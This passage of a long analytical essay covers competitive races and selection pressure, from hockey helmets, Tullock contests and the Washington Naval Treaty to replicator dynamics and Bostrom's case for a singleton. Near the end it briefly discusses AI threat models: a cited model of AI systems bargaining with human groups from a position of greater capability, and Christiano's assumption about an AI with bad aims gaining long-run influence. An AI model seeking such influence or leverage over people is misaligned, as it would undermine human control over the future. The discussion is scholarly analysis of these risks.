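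But the right remedy depends on why players go without helmets. A player who wants an edge will take his helmet off even if everyone else is wearing one, so a helmet rule has to be enforced. If he only fears ridicule, he is in a stag hunt and will gladly wear his helmet once the others wear theirs. Schelling also notes that a rule can change what a choice means. A baseball player doesn't seem timid for wearing a batting helmet that his league requires.

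When the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory in 1979, it exempted players who already had professional contracts. Most players were wearing helmets by then, which suggests that playing without one gave only a small advantage, and that custom and ridicule were much of the reason players had gone without. The most famous example of positional competition may therefore have been largely a stag hunt.

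Frank applies the argument more widely, under the name "positional arms race". His examples include families bidding for houses near good schools, as in Alexander's two-income trap, and employees who stay until eight in the evening to improve their chances of promotion. When everyone stays late, their chances are about the same as before. He also uses the argument to criticize a common way of measuring what people want. If a worker takes a risky job at $1,000 over a safe one at $900, economists usually conclude that the extra safety is worth less than $100 to him. Frank replies that the worker may want the money only to keep up with other parents bidding for the same houses, and that the rules people vote for may be better evidence of what they value. That seems right for hockey players who vote for helmets. But a vote also binds people who would have taken the risk for reasons unrelated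 to rank, and the rule makes them worse off.

### A contest with numbers

The standard model of such races goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock. Several rivals compete for one prize, and each rival's chance of winning equals his share of everyone's total spending. Let the prize be worth 100. If you spend *x* and your rivals spend *Y* between them, you can expect to gain

100*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

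One more unit of spending adds 100*Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² to your expected winnings. You gain by spending more until that falls to 1, so your best reply to your rivals is *x* = √(100*Y*) − *Y*. If *n* equal rivals each make their best reply to the others, each spends 100(*n* − 1)/*n*².

Two rivals therefore spend 25 each. Each wins half the time, for an expected gain of 50 − 25 = 25. Tossing a coin for the prize would give them the same chances and an expected gain of 50 each. Five rivals spend 16 each, or 80 in total, and each has an expected gain of 4. As more rivals enter, their total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

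A new technique that doubles what each unit of spending achieves doesn't help the rivals if both adopt it, because they still have equal chances and still spend 25 each. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, makes a similar point about clothes, that a nice suit is one that compares well with other people's. But a rival who is the only one with the technique wins two times out of three. Both then spend about 22, and he expects a gain of 44 while the other expects 11. Each rival would therefore pay up to 19 to be the only one with the technique, and up to 14 to catch up if the other already had it. If both pay, they are worse off than if nobody had invented it.

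### What a cap, a tax and a smaller prize do

If the two rivals agree to spend no more than 10 each, each still wins half the time. Each now expects a net gain of 40 instead of 25, because each spends 15 less.

The cap also gives each contestant a reason to cheat. If one spends 10, the other does best by spending about 22, which earns him about 47 instead of the 40 he would get by complying. The honest contestant is left with about 22, less than the 25 he would have expected with no cap. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so by the penalty formula the expected fine has to exceed about 7 to deter cheating.

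How large the temptation is depends on how strict the cap is:

| Cap on each rival | Saving for each | Cheater's best spending | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 24 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 | about 22 | about 7 |
| 4 | 21 | 16 | 18 |
| 1 | 24 | 9 | 32 |

A loose cap saves less than a tight one but needs little policing. With a cap of 1, a cheater can win nine times out of ten by spending 9, which is less than he would have spent without a cap. Rivals who can't inspect each other well may therefore do better with a loose cap than with a very tight one.

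In this respect a cap resembles any other agreement in a dilemma, but its content is different. The fish farmers have to install the filters on the pipes, because the water is no cleaner otherwise. Rivals for a prize, by contrast, have the same chances under a cap of 16 as under a cap of 4. They have to agree on a limit that preserves their relative standing, since anyone who would lose rank has a reason to refuse.

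With a tax, the rivals don't have to negotiate a limit. If the government charges a 100% tax on whatever they spend on the race, every unit costs them two, and each spends 12.5 instead of 25. Each also pays 12.5 in tax, so his total outlay is still 25. But the race now uses half as many real resources, and the government can spend the tax revenue on something useful or return it to the public. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, recommends taxing positional spending in this way and compares it to charging a factory for its pollution. In the Taipei Times column, he interprets American overtime law similarly. Employers have to pay a premium for every hour above 40 a week, which makes long hours more expensive without forbidding them.

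Taxes need inspectors too, because a rival who hides his spending avoids the tax. Shrinking the prize doesn't need them. Rivals compete only for the difference between winning and losing. Suppose the winner gets 70 and the loser 30, instead of 100 and nothing. Both are sure of 30 and compete for the remaining 40. Each spends 10 and expects 40, exactly as under the cap of 10, but neither gains by secretly spending more, because 10 is the best reply to 10. An employer can shrink the prize by narrowing the pay gap between those who win promotion and those who don't, and a government can do it with a progressive income tax. But this requires somebody who controls the prizes, and in a war nobody can guarantee the loser 30% of what was at stake.

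### How much people care about rank

The contest model works for purely selfish people who want money. Frank's case for taxing houses and cars also requires that people value such things partly by comparison with what others have.

His argument also requires people to care more about rank in some goods than in others. In his example, people choose between a house of 4,000 square feet when others have 6,000 and one of 3,000 when others have 2,000. He reports that most choose the smaller house. They also choose between four weeks' holiday when others get six and two weeks when others get one, and most prefer four. If people cared equally about rank in both, the status they lost by working through their holidays would offset the status they gained from a bigger house, and there would be no race. Because they care more about rank in housing, they buy too much house and take too little time off.

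Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested the idea in 1998 with a survey at the Harvard School of Public Health. Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, report that 56% of the respondents would rather earn more than other people than have a higher income but earn less than others. Prices were the same in both cases, so these respondents were choosing to give up real purchasing power. In similar experiments, about half of some 200 law students at the University of Chicago made the same choice. Solnick and Hemenway found that concern for rank was weakest for holidays, which fits Frank's account.

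The survey questions were hypothetical, and people may have had other reasons for their answers. Judge Richard Posner objected that relative pay carries information, because being paid much less than a colleague who does similar work is a sign that something is wrong. Frank and Sunstein accept this but think it irrelevant, since they don't propose to make all incomes equal. But it does affect how to read the survey, because some respondents may have pictured a low rank as a sign of a failing career.

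Later evidence also supports the claim that some goods are more positional than others. In 2007 Fredrik Carlsson, Olof Johansson-Stenman and Peter Martinsson published a choice experiment with a random sample of Swedes. On average, income and cars were highly positional. Leisure and car safety were much less so, and leisure may not have been positional at all.

Some evidence comes from behaviour as well. David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite studied American women whose sisters had no paid job. These women were 16 to 25% more likely to work outside the home if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband did. Frank also points out that the median size of a new American house rose from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase one would expect from the growth in the median earner's income. He thinks the rich built bigger houses, which changed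 what the people just below them considered acceptable, and so on down the scale. Mortgage rates also fell a great deal in those two decades, so this is weaker evidence than the study of sisters.

The happiness surveys that Frank and Sunstein cite are even more doubtful. Richard Easterlin found that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that average happiness hardly rises as a country grows richer, which suggested that only rank mattered. In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this with data from more countries, and found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied with their lives.

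The economists Kashdan and Klein object that taxing the goods Frank dislikes helps only if people compete less over whatever they turn to instead. They argue that leisure and government activity may be positional too. A man who can't impress his neighbours with a car may try to impress them with a trip to Antarctica, and governments sometimes build things to impress. The Swedish results are evidence against their claim about leisure, at least on average. Frank's critics also tend to accuse him of rewarding envy. He has a good answer, which is that parents of ordinary means have to keep up with what others spend on housing or send their children to worse schools, whether or not they envy anybody.

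### Long hours in law firms

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) studied two large law firms in *Rat Race Redux*. Young lawyers, called associates, compete for several years to become partners, who share the firm's profits. Because they share profits, partners want new partners who will work hard. They can't see how hard an associate will work after promotion, so they look at how many hours the associate has billed. Associates know this and bill more hours than they would like, and the partners raise their expectations.

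Associates in the survey could choose more pay for the same hours, the same pay for fewer hours, or even more pay for longer hours. The first two options each amounted to a 5% rise in hourly pay. Nearly two thirds wanted fewer hours. Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that over half the associates in a more recent survey of Generation Z lawyers said they would give up part of their salary to bill less.

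Answers like these show that associates feel overworked, but not why firms don't offer them shorter hours for less pay. Landers and colleagues' explanation is that a firm offering short hours on its own would attract the people its partners don't want to share profits with. A cap would therefore have to cover competing firms as well. Overtime law might have acted as a tax on long hours, but it exempts lawyers.

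The race may also have a benefit. Barlevy and Neal, in *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, argue that an excellent partner is worth far more to a firm than a colleague who is merely competent and experienced, and that heavy workloads help firms find out who is suited to the job. If they are right, shorter hours for everyone would make firms take longer to find their best partners or choose worse ones. The surveys can't show whether they are right, because associates would dislike the hours either way.

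The same objection applies to any race whose losers produce something useful to other people, such as a race to find a vaccine. In the contest between two rivals, a cap of 10 reduces total spending by 30. If each unit of spending is worth 0.4 to other people, the cap saves the rivals 30 and everyone else loses 12, so it is still worthwhile. If each unit is worth more than 1 to other people, the cap does more harm than good. A search for new drugs may produce a great deal of value for other people, while bidding for a fixed number of houses produces very little.

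### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large fleets of new battleships. Japan was spending nearly a third of its government's budget on the navy. Each country wanted the ships mostly because the others were building them. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit each country's total battleship tonnage. The limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan (a ratio of 5:5:3), and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

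The contest model shows why unequal countries would want limits set in a ratio instead of a single shared limit. Suppose the prize is worth 200 to a strong country and 100 to a weak one. Without a treaty, the strong country spends about 44 and the weak one 22, so the strong one wins two times out of three. Their expected gains, after spending, are about 89 for the strong country and 11 for the weak one. A shared limit of 20 would give them equal chances and cut the strong country's expected gain to 80, so it would refuse. Limits of 20 and 10 keep the odds at two to one and raise the expected gains to about 113 and 23.

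Agreeing on a ratio was still hard. Japan wanted 7 tons for every 10 American tons and settled for 6. American code-breakers had read the telegrams telling Japan's delegates how far they could give way. Japan also got a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

The five navies largely kept to the limits on battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide. Much of the rivalry moved to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but not in number. The navies began building cruisers up to the permitted size, and Italy and Japan built some that secretly exceeded it. A conference in Geneva failed to agree on cruiser numbers in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan did not settle on limits until 1930.

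The better the substitute for capped spending, the less a cap saves. If the two equal rivals are capped at 10 but can also buy an uncapped substitute that improves their chances half as much per unit, each spends 5 on it, and the cap saves them 10 each instead of 15. If the substitute is just as effective as ordinary spending, each spends 15 on it and the cap saves nothing. If it is less than two fifths as effective, neither buys any. A cruiser could not take a battleship's place in a fleet action, so the treaty probably saved its members a good deal of money even though some spending shifted to cruisers.

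Another weakness of a fixed ratio is that it preserves the standing countries have when they sign, so a country that expects to rise gives up more than one that expects to stay where it is. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained influence as Japan's ambitions in Asia grew. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and in November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

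## Selection pressure: changing what survives

Under selection, the parties to an agreement may not last as long as the agreement, as the five countries that signed the Washington treaty did. Suppose a campaigner persuades every restaurant owner on a high-rent street to let people linger over coffee. They all keep their word, but some fall behind on the rent and close. A few of the newcomers who take over the premises have never heard of the campaign and hurry their customers, and they stay in business. Some years later, the restaurants on the street hurry their customers as much as before, though nobody has tried to drive anyone out.

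### How fast a type takes over

The replicator rule describes this process. A type's share of the population grows when the type grows faster than average and shrinks when it grows more slowly. Let *x* be the type's share, *w* its growth factor (1.05 means that 100 members become 105 in one period) and *w̄* the average growth factor of the whole population. The share in the next period is

*x*′ = *xw*/*w̄*.

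Suppose hurried restaurants make up 1% of the total and have a growth factor of 1.05, while the others have a growth factor of 1. The average growth factor is then 1.0005, and the hurried share rises from 1% to about 1.05% in one period. Over many periods, the ratio of hurried restaurants to others is easier to follow. It starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.05 each period. The hurried restaurants reach half of the total when 1.05^*t* = 99, which takes about 94 periods. Their share grows slowly at first and is still only 9% after 47 periods, half of the time needed.

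| Growth advantage per period | Periods to go from 1% to half |
|---|---|
| 5% | 94 |
| 2% | 232 |
| 1% | 462 |
| None | Never, except by chance |
| The other type grows 5% faster | Never; the share falls to about 0.01% in 94 periods |

The same arithmetic shows how long the effects of persuasion last. If 90% of restaurants are hurried and a campaign reduces that share to 50%, it returns to 90% after 45 periods. If the campaign reduces it to 1%, the return takes 139 periods.

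A permanent campaign does better. If it converts 2% of the hurried restaurants in every period, their share settles at 58%. To eliminate them, it has to convert nearly 5% in every period for as long as hurrying is an advantage.

### Four levers

A more general formula, the Price equation, shows what else could slow selection down. It is named after George Price and applies to any trait that can be measured, such as how many minutes customers stay at the table. Let *z* be the trait, *z̄* its average and Δ a change from one period to the next. Then

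*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), measures how much members with more of the trait tend to grow faster. It equals Var(*z*) × β, where Var(*z*) is how much the trait varies and β is the extra growth that comes with one more unit of the trait. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the average change in the trait between a member and its successors, weighted by growth.

Suppose successors keep only a fraction *h* of whatever made their predecessor different from the average. The last term is then (*h* − 1) × Var(*z*) × β, and the whole equation shrinks to

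*w̄*Δ*z̄* = *h* × Var(*z*) × β.

In the restaurant example, let *z* be 1 for a restaurant that hurries its customers and 0 for one that doesn't. With exact copying (*h* = 1), the variation is 0.01 × 0.99 and β is 0.05, so the share of restaurants that hurry their customers rises from 1% to about 1.05%, as before.

Because the right-hand side is a product, a change in any one factor changes the speed of selection:

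| Lever | Example on the street | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less variation | The landlord lets only to leisurely restaurants | No change until a hurried one gets in |
| Less faithful copying (lower *h*) | New owners learn little from those who survived | At *h* = 0.5, a takeover takes about twice as long |
| A different link between trait and success (β changes sign) | The city taxes quick turnover heavily | Hurried restaurants decline |
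| Weaker competition (β closer to zero) | Rents fall | A takeover takes longer |

Lower rents also relieve selection pressure, so the claim that only a new fitness criterion or a single dominant actor can do so is too strong. The claim is closer to the truth for reversing selection, since only the changed link does that among these four levers. But a delay can still be worthwhile. Cutting a 5% advantage to 1% delays the takeover by nearly 370 periods, and if a period is a year, much else will have changed by then.

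### Bostrom's two options

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers how people might control selection in a population that copies itself almost perfectly. Bostrom imagines uploads, people who run as software copies of their own brains and can duplicate themselves at will. Some outsource arithmetic to a specialised module, then language, then decisions about their own lives. They get more done than those who prefer to think for themselves, which becomes a hobby. The result could be a rich and complicated economy with nobody conscious in it. In another version, the survivors are conscious but do only dull work. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, but asks what anyone could do if evolution were heading towards one of them.

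The only two solutions he sees are to prevent the harmful variants from arising and to change the fitness function so that beings who enjoy their lives, whom he calls eudaemonic, are also the ones who spread.

Prevention uses the first lever, variation. Bostrom thinks that advanced societies could stop random copying errors, because error-correcting codes can make copies as exact as needed. But new variants would also arise from combining modules in new ways, from learning and growing up, and from new ideas. Stopping all of these might require a society to ban experiments and never reorganise itself, which he thinks undesirable in itself. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves many times and give up leisure if it helped them spread. For prevention to work, they would first have to disappear from the population, and he can't see a practical and ethical way for that to happen.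 He therefore calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main strategy, though he would use it against particular dangers, for example with laws against building powerful AI that is hostile to human values.

Under the replicator rule, a harmful type with a 5% advantage takes 94 periods to grow from 1% of the population to half. If better prevention cuts its starting share to 0.01%, it takes 189 periods, so making the type a hundred times rarer only doubles the delay.

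The remaining option is to change the fitness function. Bostrom rejects the complaint that this would prop up the unfit, because laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already help decide who prospers. A ban on outsourcing one's mental functions would be simple but inefficient, because he assumes that outsourcing is the best way to do many jobs. He would rather tax it and subsidise eudaemonic beings, the minds that keep their functions together. People would then outsource only where it helped most, and the government could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic beings to thrive. He cares about how many resources these beings have and doesn't want to eliminate every mindless system, since many would be harmless or useful.

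The subsidy matters because it can let both types survive, which is what Bostrom wanted. Suppose growth depends on income, and outsourcers have a 5% advantage. If the government taxes them and discards the revenue, any rate below about 4.8% only slows their takeover, and any higher rate eliminates them. If it gives the revenue to the other type, a 2% tax holds the outsourcers at 58% of the population. Their share is stable because the subsidy per recipient rises when outsourcers become more common, which makes the other type grow faster, and falls when they become rarer, which lets them recover.

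Bostrom gives several reasons why a tax might be needed, even though people who value such lives could pay for them voluntarily. Powerful outsourcers might rob the others, or get governments to pass laws in their favour. Values might drift over the generations, and more often in one direction than the other. The survival of people who enjoy life is also a public good, so a million people might all want it and each leave the others to pay, which is the same kind of dilemma the fish farmers face.

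### Hens chosen by the cage

Egg producers have tried changing the criterion they use to select hens. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs also means breeding from the most aggressive ones, which peck and even eat the others, as Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*. *The Impact of Early-Life Cecal Microbiota Transplantation on Social Stress*, a paper on gut bacteria in hens, reports that more than 20 years of selection in one commercial line raised egg production significantly, while deaths linked to aggression rose about tenfold among birds with untrimmed beaks.

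In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began selecting hens by the cage instead. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). Between the second generation and the sixth, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Some of that rise came from hens living longer, an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, but the survivors also laid more often. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

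Tiokhin and colleagues use a version of the Price equation that makes it clear why this worked. It splits selection into a part between groups and a part within them:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = (variance between cages × slope between cages) + (variance within cages × slope within cages).

Suppose that a hen that pecks one unit more lays 2 more eggs, and that each extra unit of average pecking in a cage reduces every hen's laying there by 5 eggs. Within a cage, the slope of eggs on pecking is +2, so the hens that peck most lay the most. Between cages the slope is 2 − 5 = −3, so cages with less pecking produce more eggs. If the farmer puts nine unrelated hens in each cage, only about a ninth of the variance in pecking lies between cages. Breeding from the best individual layers then gives selection on pecking of −3 × 1/9 + 2 × 8/9, or about +1.4, and pecking spreads. Breeding from the best whole cages leaves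 only the between-cage term, −3 × 1/9, so pecking declines. Housing relatives together, as Muir did, increases the differences between cages and speeds up the decline.

Muir housed his unselected hens one to a cage, so he had no unselected line in shared cages to show how much of the change came from breeding. The unselected hens' mortality was 9.1%, so by the end the selected birds survived about as well together as the others did alone. In a later comparison, *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) reports that the gentler line had significantly lower mortality at 58 weeks than both a control group and a commercial line. However, its mortality in shared cages was 20%, well above Muir's best figure.

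*Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which selection between groups works best: small groups of close relatives, few migrants, and failed groups that leave no survivors to breed elsewhere. Muir could arrange these conditions because he decided which birds bred, but most biologists think this combination is too rare in nature to explain much cooperation.

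### How strong selection is in markets

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that markets can select good business methods even if nobody knows what they are doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Before long the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might think they had chosen it wisely. In the same way, firms that happen to use profitable methods survive, and others imitate them.

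In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes some profit, which is much easier than making the largest profit possible. A restaurant with a loyal clientele or a cheap lease can let customers linger and still make a profit. Selection gets stricter if efficient rivals push prices down until only the best methods cover their costs. How often this happens is a factual question.

There is good evidence that more productive firms tend to displace less productive ones. But researchers have usually measured productivity by revenue, which combines how much a firm produces with how much it charges. A bakery that bakes 100 loaves per worker and sells them at $2 takes in $200 per worker, while one that bakes 80 and sells them at $3 takes in $240. The second looks more productive although it bakes less bread per worker. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and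 Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on prices and quantities. They found that efficient producers tend to charge less, and that efficiency and demand each affect survival independently. Earlier studies had combined the two and so understated the effect of each. The paper also showed that new firms charge lower prices than established ones, so revenue measures had understated their productivity.

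Markets select for profitability, and efficiency is only one way to be profitable. This can help the leisurely restaurant, because customers who like to linger may pay more for their coffee. It is less good when a firm can charge more because its customers have nowhere else to go, and Foster and colleagues warn that high prices can reflect this kind of market power as well as demand.

None of this shows how strong selection is on a particular trait. That depends on how much the trait affects the chance of failure, not on the overall failure rate. Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Suppose that 50% of hurried restaurants and 52% of leisurely ones close in that time, and that newcomers copy the survivors they see. The ratio of hurried to leisurely restaurants then grows by about 4% every five years, and hurried restaurants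 need more than 500 years to go from 1% to half of the total. If the closure rates were 40% and 60%, they would need less than 60 years. Most restaurants may close for reasons that have little to do with whether they hurry their customers.

Zvi thinks that people who despair about Moloch imagine competition to be far more perfect than it is. He finds that most of Alexander's examples have turned out better than the theory predicts. Many families spend reasonable amounts on housing, few employers pay only the minimum wage, and most cells are not cancerous. His list is good evidence against the claim that competition has already destroyed everything of value. It is weaker evidence about the future, because slow selection is hard to detect in its early stages. A type with a 1% advantage that starts at 1% of the population reaches only about 7% after 200 periods. Zvi makes an exception for artificial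 general intelligence and other very strong optimisers, because he doesn't expect our luck to hold against them.

The next post in his series, *Perfect Competition*, adds that systems which sacrifice everything to short-term competition tend not to last. People in them stop maintaining roads and raising children, and a shock eventually destroys the system. This protection depends on shocks continuing, and the post concedes that a more static and technologically advanced world might have fewer of them. It also says that fear of perfect competition can cause damage even without the competition itself. An owner who expects hurried rivals to ruin him may start hurrying his own customers years before any rival appears. Persuasion can help in this case, because he is reacting to a forecast that may be wrong.

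### Slack

Alexander returned to the subject in *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), which argues that weaker competition can produce stronger competitors. Slack, a term he takes from Zvi, is the room to do something unprofitable and survive. He imagines animals that could evolve eyes in three steps. Each step makes them need 1% more food, and an eye is useless until all three parts are there. If the fittest animal always wins, those with only one part die out and the species stays blind. Where food is plentiful or luck matters more, some of them survive and reproduce, and their descendants can complete the eye, which gives them a huge advantage. Some competition is still necessary, because without it the finished eye would not spread.

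He compares the animals to a researcher who has to get through three stages of a project before it might yield an important discovery. If the university reviews her every year, she will lose her job to a colleague with five fashionable papers, but tenure gives her the slack to keep working on the project.

But no individual can create slack just by competing less, because the others will outcompete it. Selection favors traits that help now, however much harm they cause later. On another of his imaginary planets, a solar flare once in an eon kills every animal without a shield. Animals with shields need 1% more food, so between flares the animals without them take over, and the next flare kills nearly everything.

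Alexander's remedy is a second layer of competition. Companies compete with one another, and each can impose rules on its employees, who would otherwise spend their time on office politics. Universities do the same with tenure. If the rules help the company or university succeed, they spread. He admits that this doesn't always happen, and it depends on competition between organizations rewarding the right thing. A university whose ranking depends on this year's papers has little reason to let anyone work for years without publishing.

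### When the new criterion is gamed

Whoever changes a fitness criterion has to choose something to measure. Suppose the city tries to save leisurely restaurants by giving rent relief to any restaurant whose customers stay at least 90 minutes on average. Letting people linger reduces a restaurant's growth by 5%, and the relief increases it by 6%, so leisurely restaurants now grow 1% faster than ordinary hurried ones. But an owner can also hurry his customers and falsify the times on his receipts. If falsifying reduces growth by 1%, his restaurant grows 5% faster than the ordinary ones. Falsifiers then go from 1% to half of the restaurants receiving relief in about 118 periods.

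Audits can fix this if they cost a restaurant that falsifies its receipts more than 4% on average, by the same penalty formula. But some gaming involves no dishonesty. A restaurant whose kitchen takes 40 minutes to serve soup also qualifies for the relief. Its receipts are accurate and its owner may never have thought about the rule, but restaurants like it can still spread if they earn enough.

Something similar seems to have happened with insects. Slate Star Codex describes, without giving a source, an experiment in which scientists killed off groups of insects that grew too numerous and rewarded groups that stayed small. The scientists hoped to breed insects that had fewer young, but the insects kept having plenty of young and ate those of others. The story is probably about Michael Wade's work with flour beetles. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*,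 a review of such experiments, confirms that Wade's selection of whole groups succeeded by the measure he used, because it changed the groups' numbers in the intended direction.

Tiokhin and colleagues cite Campbell's law, which holds that the more a measure counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it. They expect the most corruption where the measure is only weakly linked to the goal. Muir's measure was strongly linked to its goal, since dead hens lay no eggs and making hens more miserable doesn't easily raise a cage's egg production. Scientists' citation counts are much easier to inflate. Adding a reward can also weaken people's existing motives for behaving well, as when colleagues who used to review papers out of duty start to ask how reviewing will help their careers.

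A criterion therefore needs revising as new ways to game it appear, and someone must have the power to revise it. Muir had that power over his hens, but a government that taxes its most efficient firms or minds still has to compete with countries that don't, which is why Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could keep selection under control.

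## Whether controlling selection requires a single dominant actor

A country may control selection inside its borders by taxing its most efficient firms and minds to support the types its people value, but it could still lose ground to neighbours without such a tax. Selection would then "simply reemerge at a higher level", as Bostrom puts it, this time among countries.

Bostrom argues that supporting the valued types lowers a power's productivity somewhat, so powers that don't support them grow faster. In the long run, the faster powers wipe out the slower ones, push them to the margins or force them to drop the policy. He concludes that only a singleton escapes this, because it has no outside competitors to exploit its lost productivity. He adds that a government that expects to fall behind may cut its support before anyone has overtaken it.

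### What counts as a singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and land allocation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten would qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

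Some of his other examples have no government. He would count all advanced cultures as one agency if they came to hold the same basic values. He would also count a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted such a code and can check who keeps it, everyone else has a selfish reason to adopt it. A singleton could also leave most of life alone and enforce only a few background rules.

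The argument for a "single dominant actor" requires only that nobody can get ahead by abandoning the policy. The actor need not be a ruler, and a stable alliance of leading powers, which is also on Bostrom's list, might be enough. This makes it easier to defend the claim that only a singleton can control selection, but it also makes that claim a poor argument for any particular singleton, such as Alexander's Gardener.

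### Whether valued policies slow growth

Some policies that people value pay for themselves. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert compared social spending across countries and over two centuries, and found no clear sign that countries with large welfare states had grown more slowly. He explains this partly by the way these countries raise money through taxes that do little economic damage and spend much of it on things that help people work, such as schools and child care.

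Bostrom's argument doesn't cover policies like these, because he assumes that the valued types are less productive. If they weren't, they would need no protection. So the first step is true by assumption for some values and false for others, and nobody knows how many values are in each group. In a 2024 essay on control and AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists this among the empirical questions one would have to settle before accepting Alexander's story.

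Lindert's evidence may also be a poor guide to the distant future. Schools pay for themselves partly because employers need people who can read. If machines did nearly all the work, schools would cost as much as before but add little to output, so a country that closed them might grow faster than one that kept them.

### How much time a coalition has

Suppose a coalition of powers that support the valued types holds 90% of the world's resources and outsiders hold the other 10%, a ninth as much. If the ratio of the outsiders' resources to the coalition's grows by 2% a year, the outsiders catch up when 1.02^*t* = 9, which takes about 111 years. If the ratio grows by 20% a year, they catch up in about 12 years.

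| Outsiders' yearly gain on the coalition | Years to draw level from 10% | From 1% | From 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 111 | 232 | 349 |
| 5% | 45 | 94 | 142 |
| 20% | 12 | 25 | 38 |

As with harmful types inside a population, the growth advantage matters much more than the starting share.

At 2%, the coalition has several generations to win over the outsiders, copy their technology or find that their advantage was temporary. At 20%, it has less time than governments often need to reach an agreement. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to enter into force.

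The coalition can also lose share without dying out. If it grows by 3% a year, it will be more than 25 times as rich as when it started by the time outsiders with a 2% advantage catch up. Bostrom distinguishes these two senses of being outcompeted, and thinks that even the milder one would be a disaster, because the fast growers would take all the resources that nobody yet owned. He also doubts that they would respect a much weaker neighbour's property forever. Both worries are reasonable, but they depend on how much unclaimed territory is left and how many resources defence takes, not just on growth rates.

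### What a coalition can do to outsiders

Bostrom's third step assumes that the coalition does nothing while the outsiders catch up, but it could charge them for trading with its members. Suppose resources yield 5% a year everywhere. The coalition spends two fifths of this income on what its members value and reinvests the rest, so it grows by 3%. The outsiders reinvest everything and grow by 5%, so they gain about 2% a year on the coalition. To cancel this advantage, the coalition has to take two fifths of their income, the same share it spends on what its own members value.

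But the coalition can only charge for what crosses its border. If half of the outsiders' income comes from trade with the coalition, and they bear the whole charge, the charge has to be 80% to stop them growing faster. If less than 40% of their income comes from this trade, even a complete ban leaves them growing faster.

At first the coalition can withstand such a dispute much better than the outsiders. When the outsiders hold a tenth of the world's resources, trade that provides half of their income provides less than 6% of the coalition's. But this advantage shrinks as the outsiders grow and can trade more with each other, so a charge works best early, when the threat looks small and few governments want to pay for a response.

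The coalition also faces a dilemma of its own, because each member would rather leave the response to the others. A member that secretly trades with outsiders profits while the rest keep up the pressure. The Montreal Protocol's members had an easier task because their trade restrictions protected their own industries.

If the outsiders need something that only the coalition has, such as a rare mineral, the coalition can demand more, but it loses this advantage if its members compete with each other to sell. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between people and AI systems, including a case where an AI can buy an input it depends on from any of several identical groups of people. Each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI needs the input. The same would happen to competing coalition members, so they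 have to sell only jointly.

Scarcity also tends to ease over time. After China restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian mine and in ways of using less. Within about a decade, China's share of Japan's supply had fallen from roughly 90% to roughly 60%. Control over supply that weakens this slowly would be much more useful against rivals who need a century to catch up than against rivals who need 12 years.

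Making membership valuable, as in Bostrom's self-enforcing code, would take fewer resources. Suppose following the code lowers a power's growth by 2 percentage points a year, while favours from other followers add 5 points if everyone follows it and proportionally less if followers hold only part of the world's resources. Members then grow faster than outsiders once followers hold more than 40% of those resources. At 90%, members gain 4.5 points and lose 2, so they grow faster than outsiders. At 20%, they gain 1 point and lose 2, so they fall behind, and selection works against the code until its followers' share passes 40%.

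A large coalition may therefore be able to control selection while it still has rivals. If it succeeds completely, the rivals join and it becomes a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, without conquering the world. It fails if the outsiders don't need to trade with it, or if they grow so fast that its members can't agree on a response in time.

### Copying the rivals

An actor with good values could also do everything its rivals do and use what it gains differently later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano examined a version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad aims could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. They would not have to decide in advance how to use that influence.

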